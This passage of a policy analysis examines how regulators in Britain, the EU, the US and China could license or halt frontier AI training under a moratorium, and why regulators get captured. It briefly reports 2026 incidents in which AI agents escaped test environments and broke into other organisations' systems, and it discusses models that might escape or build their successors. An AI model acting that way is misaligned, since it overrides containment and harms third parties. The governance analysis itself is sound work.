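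The safety-case rule is the only one that puts the burden of proof on the developer; under the others, the regulator has to prove that a system falls under the ban. To show that a model can escape, officials would have to test it or study its design and logs. They could also forbid a connection to an outside network, even one the network's owner had authorised, if they judged it unsafe by design. Superintelligence would be the hardest to prove, because there is no accepted test of whether a system surpasses people at general tasks, and a model could pass such a test only after the developer had built what the law forbids.

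In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter thought its ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software written by people. Another commenter pointed out that training produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system this way. The definition seems to cover them. AI companies could still sell such systems but could no longer use them to develop new models, and their engineers already rely on them to write code. A workable ban would have to specify how much AI assistance is allowed in developing new models.

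*A Narrow Path* proposes a regulator that could halt a training run, close the whole project, permanently revoke the company's licences, have the team responsible dismissed, and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. In most countries, a court would have to impose the heaviest of these penalties. American courts might limit even the regulator's power to impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency ControlAI takes as its model, could not impose civil penalties for fraud without a jury trial. Any auction would also need to exclude the weights of prohibited models, because selling them would transfer the danger to the buyer.

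### The British bill

ControlAI has since drafted a full statute for the United Kingdom, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would give the main powers to a government minister, the Home Secretary, who would make the detailed rules, send inspectors and order companies to stop. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for it.

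The bill makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, whether on purpose or through reckless disregard of the risk. It sets no compute threshold and requires no licences. It defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security if it overpowered or bypassed the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The bill also bans automated AI research, which answers part of the objection to the earlier ban. Developers could use AI systems as assistants, but the systems could not shape the research agenda or its methods unless a person had approved both before each important stage. A company could get around this rule by having somebody approve whatever the AI proposed.

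The minister would have two ways to halt a project:

- A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.
- An emergency direction requires no violation at all. The minister must reasonably believe that a listed skill, such as hacking or manipulating people, is approaching a level that threatens national security. The direction lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it after giving Parliament the reasons.

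The emergency direction suits a moratorium better than withdrawing a licence does, because officials could act before anyone had broken the law. The penalties are a weaker fit. Developing superintelligence carries up to life imprisonment, and companies can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A convicted developer would also forfeit the weights, code and hardware involved, and the court would normally have to order their destruction. Defying an order to stop carries at most two years in prison, so a director who ignored the minister would face the heavier sentence only if prosecutors could also prove the development offence.

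The bill will probably not pass. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government will not support it but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel has also proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as a last resort.

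### The European Commission

The European Union has gone furthest in writing powers over frontier models into law. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, but the developer does not need its permission. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that only the Commission can enforce these rules.

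The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can tell the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in the European market, or withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. That is a large penalty, but a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might accept it.

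The European Commission's first serious test as an AI regulator concerns models that caused trouble before they went on sale. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

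Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition would be hard to apply to an agent that escapes and breaks into a real company without anyone planning it. The Commission has two stronger arguments that the Act applies. The exemption does not cover tests of a model that the company was already selling. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that the duty to manage risks begins then too.

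The Commission may well win against companies that sell in Europe, because they will want to keep selling there. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and never offered it to anyone would have a much stronger claim to the exemption. A moratorium is meant to stop such a laboratory, so European legislators would need to remove the exemption for training runs above the treaty's limit.

### What the American government can do now

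No American agency can require a licence to train a model. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

The White House spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration's words and actions after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills, in April 2026. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June, though an executive order cannot create new powers. The administration has also used export controls against Anthropic's models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, reports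 that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The article describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

Export controls are poorly suited to enforcing a moratorium. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals at home. This can cut a developer off from foreign customers and disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreigners, but a company with American staff could still train a model of any size in an American data centre without exporting anything. The government's informal influence probably matters more, since developers want federal contracts and goodwill. Like an executive order, though, that influence lasts only as long as a president wants it to.

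### The bills before Congress

Three bills would establish the regulator in law. All three place it in the Commerce Department, whereas ControlAI prefers an agency outside the department. All would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who tests the models and how early the government can intervene.

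The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The first version scaled its duties to the size of the developer and set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator's decision to block a model would be harder to defend in court.

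Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER. This is licensing, but it covers only release, so a developer could still train the model and study it privately.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit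 how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many "inputs" go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Computation is an input, so CAISI could perhaps use this power to cap training runs. It is less clear that it could set the cap low enough to halt progress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic importance, and a power to set an industry's pace may not clearly include the power to stop it. A moratorium statute should explicitly allow the agency to forbid all training above a stated amount of computation. The SAFE draft is also slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures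 would take 18 months to start.

A fourth bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is much closer to a moratorium. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written its rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that may include models already on sale, and a court would have to guess where the line was. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

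Other proposals each cover one part of the problem. A bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrictions, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published six principles for a law in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) identifies federal testing as central to her framework.

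None of these is near passage. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then be in control, which should help, but the president can veto what they pass.

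### China's registration system

China already requires something like a licence, though for a different purpose. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, a developer submits its model to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for approval before launch. National standards describe how to prepare, for instance by testing whether the model refuses forbidden questions. Much of this process concerns political content, and a model that answers questions about Tiananmen as the censors require can still be good at hacking.

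The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The exemption is similar to the European one.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That includes training, so the standards could apply to work inside laboratories. The announcement did not create a power to refuse a training run. To enforce a moratorium, Chinese officials would need that power, and it would have to cover state laboratories.

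### The gap

| Body | Can it refuse a training run? | Can it stop one? | Can it act on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force today** | | | |
| European Commission | No | No clear power before a model reaches the market | Yes, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| US government | No | No general power | Partly, through export controls and informal approval |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | No | Not under its AI rules | Yes, for services offered to the public |
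| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No, it can only test and advise |
| **Proposed** | | | |
| ControlAI's regulator | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Home Secretary under the British bill | By order, if a violation is likely or security is at risk | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator under the SAFE AI Act | Perhaps, by limiting inputs | Perhaps, by emergency order | Yes |

None of today's regulators could refuse permission for a training run. Their powers begin when a company offers a model to customers, because most of the laws started as product regulation. That timing suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which harms nobody until somebody uses it, but it is much less suitable for a model that might escape or help to build its successor. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 did so before any regulator had a decision to make. A legislature could fill this gap with a few clauses,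 though finding the people to apply them would take longer.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for the federal government to check frontier models before release, and concludes that it "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also doubts the plan's reliance on private assessors, because that industry does not yet exist. With only about five frontier laboratories to test, government testers might be faster and more independent.

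Current budgets and staffs are small for such work. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other things, such as research funding. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees 94 power reactors along with other nuclear sites and materials, has nearly 3,000 employees and spends close to $1 billion a year. An AI regulator would also have to hire people whom AI companies pay far more than the civil service does.

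Enforcing a flat ban takes different staff from running a licensing system. ControlAI's regulator would have to judge whether each large model was safe enough to train, which takes scientists who understand the models about as well as their makers do. A regulator that refused every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would only have to calculate how much compute each run used, so it would need far fewer scientists. It would need more inspectors, because developers who expected a refusal would have no reason to apply, so inspectors would have to find them. Governments short of AI experts would therefore find a flat ban easier to run, at least until better algorithms made the threshold obsolete and someone had to choose a new one.

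### The case against licensing

Licensing was popular while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. OpenAI called for it, and two US senators, one from each party, proposed it, according to a Lawfare article from the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far politics then moved away from licensing. Policymakers in Washington came to worry that regulation would chill development, and the emerging consensus was only to require companies to write and publish safety frameworks. The release licence in the MONITOR Act suggests that opinion has begun to move back toward licensing.

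Cost is a common objection. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds to Cantwell's principles. Londono accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The argument applies to any layered regulation, and ControlAI's scheme has several layers. Under the American edition, companies would have to seek separate approval from each sector's regulators.

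Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which is about Britain, makes nearly the opposite argument about burden. If the law covers only the uses of AI, each sector's regulator has to solve the same problem separately. A single regulator could instead require, for example, that models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the few companies that train the models have the expertise to comply. This seems right for problems that start in the model, but it does not justify ControlAI's application licence, which would add a second layer of paperwork for businesses that cannot change the model.

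Whether federal law should override state AI laws is a separate dispute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of other organisations asked the Senate for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. They argue that AI companies have broken public trust too often to set their own rules, and that voluntary transparency lets the companies decide what to disclose. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than good. A moratorium has little need for an override, because the treaty would require every state to respect the limit, and a state that set a stricter one would not put the country in breach.

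The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that licences regulate the wrong thing. It would instead regulate any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computation passed a set amount, and focus mainly on the company's procedures. Training computation has become a poorer guide to capability because developers now get large gains by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. A spending rule would still cover companies that use this method. ControlAI can answer that its board may change the thresholds and also use benchmarks, but benchmark results come too late to stop a training run.

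Carnegie's approach is probably better for ordinary oversight. But a moratorium mainly needs a specific act to forbid, and no one wants to ban heavy spending on AI research outright. The approach would also miss a newcomer that had spent little before its first large run. A regulator could combine the two approaches by limiting computation for everyone and more closely supervising the few companies rich enough to look for ways around the limit.

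Critics also suspect that licences protect the companies that already have them, and OpenAI's early support for licensing did not reassure them. The training licence is easy to defend against this criticism, because anyone who can pay tens of millions of dollars for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP can also afford an application. The compute licence is harder to defend, because many universities and medium-sized firms can afford the hundred H100s that meet its threshold, and a cluster that size would need years to complete a run that requires a training licence. Raising the threshold would exempt most of them, but it would also leave more hardware unrecorded, and a developer could combine several small unrecorded clusters for one large run.

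## Whether the regulator can act against its own government

A government that has joined a moratorium may later want one of its own laboratories to exceed the limit. The laboratory might work for the army, or ministers might suspect that a rival state is already cheating. The regulator would then have to stop the people who choose its leaders and pay its staff. *A Narrow Path* depends on regulators doing this, and leaves cheating by governments mostly to its second phase. It proposes a halt of 20 years, the length of five American presidential terms.

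### What makes a regulator independent

Independence is a set of separate protections, and a government can grant some of them and hold back the rest. Five matter most for a moratorium:

- appointment: whether a legislature must approve the regulator's leaders or the head of government simply picks them;
- removal: whether leaders keep their posts for a fixed term unless they misbehave, or can lose them over an unwelcome decision;
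- budget: whether the money comes from fees or a long-term grant, or from a ministry that can cut it next year;
- publication: whether the regulator may announce a violation without asking a minister;
- litigation: whether it can take a violator to court itself, even when the violator is another part of the state.

Countries differ most on whether a regulator can act against its own government. In 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for exposing the email addresses of Afghans who hoped to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. The US Department of Justice has long maintained that the Environmental Protection Agency cannot sue another federal agency, because the president controls both. If an American AI regulator discovered a prohibited training run at the Pentagon, it could probably do little more than complain to the White House, which might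 have ordered the run.

ControlAI's American brief addresses how commissioners are appointed, proposes staggered terms for them, and would fund part of the regulator's budget through industry fees. ControlAI's British brief calls for an independent regulator too, but places it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Neither brief protects the regulator's leaders from dismissal or gives the regulator a right to publish its findings.

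A dispute over money can weaken a regulator before it opens. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a fully independent agency to enforce the EU's AI Act, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. Under the compromise, the Ministry of Digital Affairs will house the new authority's operational support, according to the think tank interface, which doubts that the legal safeguards will be enough in practice. The authority's board has members from the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. Those members could outvote the ministry, but they would rely on its support to do their work.

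Most countries do not yet have an AI regulator whose independence needs protecting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators and found that five of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. A government has little reason to pressure an institute that cannot refuse permission for anything, so the good relations these institutes have today are weak evidence of how they would behave if they could withhold licences.

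### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain the regulation that applies to them and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can be worth millions to each company but only pennies to each voter, so companies follow the regulator's work more closely than voters do.

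Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, and railways wanted low ones. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier loads, while states with short average rail journeys, where trucks competed best with trains, set tighter limits. This looks more like a contest between two lobbies than a victory for one, and Sam Peltzman revised the theory accordingly in 1976. In his version, a regulator gives something to each group that can help or hurt it, so capture is rarely complete.

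Later economists paid more attention to information. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, the regulator knows things about a company that the legislature doesn't, and the company can reward the regulator for keeping quiet. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in 2013 that people allege capture far too easily. They wanted evidence that a policy departed from the public interest and that the industry had worked to make it do so. A regulator that agrees with a company may have found the company's argument convincing.

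On most of these accounts, an AI regulator would be easy for companies to influence. It would supervise a handful of very rich companies, depend on them for technical knowledge, and employ people who could multiply their salaries by moving to one of them. A flat limit on computation offers some protection, because an official has no discretion over whether 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds a limit of 10²⁴. But an official could still accept a false count, or agree to treat one long run as six short ones, each under the limit. The largest companies might even welcome a halt, since they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers would be unable to catch up. Stigler's theory suggests they would lobby for exemptions more than for repeal.

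### China's regulators

The post that red-teamed *A Narrow Path* from a Chinese perspective relies on three cases, from AI and other fields, that support its argument to different degrees.

China created the State Electricity Regulatory Commission in 2002, when it broke up the national power monopoly, and borrowed the idea from Western independent regulators. But the country's economic planning agency kept control over electricity prices and the approval of large power plants. The commission could do little more than write market rules and inspect companies. Its trial market in the north-east broke down in 2006, when generators' prices rose and the commission had no power to raise what customers paid. In 2013 the government merged the commission into the National Energy Administration, which sits under the planning agency. The planning agency was older and stronger than the commission, and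 had never given up the most important decisions. The same could happen to an AI regulator in any country where the economics ministry kept control over data centres.

In October 2020, Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was preparing to sell some $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest offering in history. China's securities regulator had cleared the sale. On 24 October, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai mocking the country's financial regulation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. The officials had a legitimate concern, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. But they already knew this when they approved the sale, and press reports at the time attributed the reversal to Xi Jinping.

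The red-team post fairly cites this case as evidence that Chinese regulators lack independence, but it is poor evidence that they are weak. Within ten days of the speech, officials had stopped one of the most powerful businessmen in the country, and few Western regulators could have moved as fast. If the leadership wanted an AI moratorium, a laboratory that defied it would probably be shut down quickly. But the case leaves in doubt whether any Chinese regulator would refuse an instruction from the leadership itself.

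A 2025 report on AI safety in China describes "campaign-style enforcement" by the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology as "selective and uneven". In a campaign, officials concentrate on one problem for a few months and then turn to another. The Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025 and said two months later that it had dealt with more than 3,500 products.

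Such a campaign, if short, intense and backed by the leadership, may be the best way to move every large cluster of chips into declared facilities within the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows. Campaigns are less suited to enforcing the limit afterwards. A prohibited training run might take five months, and a laboratory that had seen a few campaigns end could start its run when the inspectors left.

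### The American president and the agencies

*A Narrow Path* assumes a kind of regulator that the United States apparently can no longer create. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two that keeping them would not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld this protection for the commission's members.

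On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding the protection unconstitutional and overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it. Otherwise, he wrote, officials would not be accountable to the president, nor the president to the people.

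The ruling formally concerns one commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The majority took executive power to include issuing rules for private parties, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name. ControlAI's regulator would do at least the first of these and probably all three. Neither staggered terms nor the rule limiting each party to a bare majority would protect its commissioners from removal. The Federal Trade Commission had such a limit, and only Republicans remained on it after the firings.

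The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, but Congress might not be able to give an AI agency the same protection. The exception depends on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which the justices trace to the first national banks, and an AI agency has no comparable predecessor. The decision is also narrow. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not let Lisa Cook, the governor it wanted to dismiss, argue her case. Cook stays in office while the lawsuit continues, and Ballotpedia quotes Roberts as writing that the final answer will depend partly on the facts.

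The effect may reach below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority used "exceptionally broad" language and mentioned no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect its members. Justice Sotomayor complained in her dissent that the majority left civil servants' fate unclear. Inspectors who could lose their jobs over an inconvenient report would be in a much weaker position than inspectors who only had a compliant boss.

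The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest American equivalent to an AI licensing agency, has already come under pressure from the president. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to overhaul its rules and approve reactors faster, and in June he fired Christopher Hanson, one of its Democratic commissioners. The commission kept working, but its remaining members could see that they might lose their jobs if they disagreed with him.

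The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. It can require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency may act, or a supermajority for certain votes, which would give the minority party a veto. Such rules make it harder for an agency to act, which hinders most agencies but could help a moratorium. If the statute itself banned large training runs and only a supermajority of commissioners could grant an exception, a president who fired the dissenters would leave the commission unable to grant one. Stopping an illegal run should require only one official's signature, although a president could also tell that official to do nothing, leaving the ban unenforced.

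For now, White House review of new models takes the place of an independent regulator. Executive Order 14409 told the security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary review for unreleased models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the government used the voluntary review within weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of the administration, objects that the White House will not publish its framework. A president could use this arrangement to halt a company at once, but nobody in it is responsible for restraining the president.

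### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, failed even though it had formal powers, trained staff and an elected government above it. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the tsunami of March 2011 and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese parliament set up an independent commission of inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former head of Japan's science council.

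The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and the product of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It found that the safety agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all electric power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but issued no order. In 1993 a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why Japan's guidelines need not cover a long loss of power.

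Kurokawa's commission used the term regulatory capture, and its findings match the theories of capture fairly closely. The companies had better technical knowledge than the officials. They also feared that stricter standards would help people who were suing them and raise doubts about reactors already in operation. The regulator shared the second fear, because admitting that a plant was unsafe meant admitting that it had been wrong to approve it. Money and careers also influenced the regulator, but it had reason to protect its reputation even without bribes. An AI regulator that had approved a laboratory's chip count for three years would be just as reluctant to admit that the count was wrong.

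Japan then created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 outside the economics ministry. Parliament must approve its commissioners, and a rule bars its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. For a decade it approved restarts slowly and refused none. In November 2024 it rejected the restart of the second reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, even though the government was pressing for more nuclear power. A democracy can therefore use a statute to create a regulator with real independence, though Japan did so only after a disaster.

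The European Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also proposes laws and conducts trade policy. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that the Commission has changed from a technocratic body into a political one. Its enforcement could therefore be too harsh or too lenient. Bruegel warns that the Act's vague concept of systemic risk leaves room for political aims, such as unfairly punishing foreign competitors. Under a moratorium, the more serious error would be leniency towards a European laboratory that the Commission hoped would catch up with its American competitors.

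### CFC-11

National leaders leave most daily enforcement to local officials, who may have their own reasons to ignore violations. China promotes local leaders partly for delivering growth and investment, and many of them have informal ties to the businesses that provide both. The best-documented recent treaty violation under such officials involved CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010.

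Governments report their CFC-11 production to the treaty's secretariat, and according to those reports it had stopped, but atmospheric measurements suggested otherwise. Two scientific networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Researchers know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can estimate from its concentration how much is entering the atmosphere. If production had stopped, the concentration should have fallen faster each year as old foam and refrigerators leaked less, but from about 2013 it fell more slowly. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that somebody was probably making the gas again.

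To find the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which catch polluted air from the Asian mainland. They used wind data to trace the spikes in CFC-11 back to their origin. At least 40 to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Nobody has traced the rest, because large parts of the world have no station near enough.

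A fact sheet by NOAA (2021) gives the best estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

In 2018 investigators on the ground from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11, a banned gas, to make polyurethane foam (HVAC&R News, *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*). The group's contacts said the gas was cheaper than the legal substitutes. One factory owner said local officers would telephone before a municipal inspection so that the factory could close for the day.

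The Chinese government acted against the factories. It announced new inspections and enforcement, closed illegal workshops and promised better monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam maker 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, and sent its manager to prison for ten months. Officials reported finding much less illegal production than the measurements implied, so many producers probably shut down without being caught.

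CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell by two-thirds between 2014–2017 and 2019. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the scientific studies and other investigations with prompting the crackdown. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, which factories usually make together with CFC-11, began to fall a year or two earlier, which suggests that production was already shrinking in 2017 and 2018. Central government inspectors investigating ordinary air pollution reached Shandong in August 2017 and may have closed some of the workshops before anyone knew about the CFC-11, though this is only a guess based on the dates.

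NOAA considers the episode a success for the treaty, and on the whole it was. The new emissions probably did not seriously delay the ozone layer's recovery, though the foam made in those years still holds between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas and will leak for decades. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce. A training run releases no gas that a neighbouring country can measure. About five years passed between the first new emissions and the announcement, which the ozone layer could tolerate, but a laboratory could finish a dozen prohibited training runs in that time. Beijing also lost almost nothing by shutting small foam workshops, and would lose far more by shutting a leading AI laboratory. The quick clean-up is therefore evidence only about cases where the central government has no wish to protect the cheating.

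### False air data and the inspectors from Beijing

In the early years of the 2013–2017 national clean-air plan, local governments in Shandong and Hebei had also under-reported air-pollution emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries.

Automating China's pollution reporting revealed the scale of such cheating. Michael Greenstone and three other economists found that cities' reported concentrations of particles jumped by about 35% as soon as automatic monitors began sending readings straight to Beijing, although the air itself had not suddenly changed. Some officials then tampered with the monitors. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, of interfering with six monitoring stations about a hundred times in a year.

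Behaviour changed more when the central government sent its own teams, bypassing the local authorities. The teams began with Hebei around the start of 2016 and had covered every province by the end of 2017. They took complaints directly from residents, and the first round ended with punishments for some 18,000 officials. The visits worked because local leaders' careers now depended on inspectors whose own careers did not depend on the province. But the visits had the usual limits of a campaign, and some towns closed every factory only until the team left.

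Local leaders like to protect AI laboratories and data centres. Hefei, in Anhui province, has the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has built an economy around cloud computing centres. A local government could delay an inspection, make a safety assessment look better than it should, or stay silent about a new building with a very large electricity supply. It would also be among the first to know about that building, since a data centre needs land, power and water, so it would help a treaty to win local officials over as sources. The red-team post suggests a tactful method taken from nuclear safeguards, in which the treaty body offers equipment, training and standard procedures as technical help, and its experts see what is going on while they provide it.

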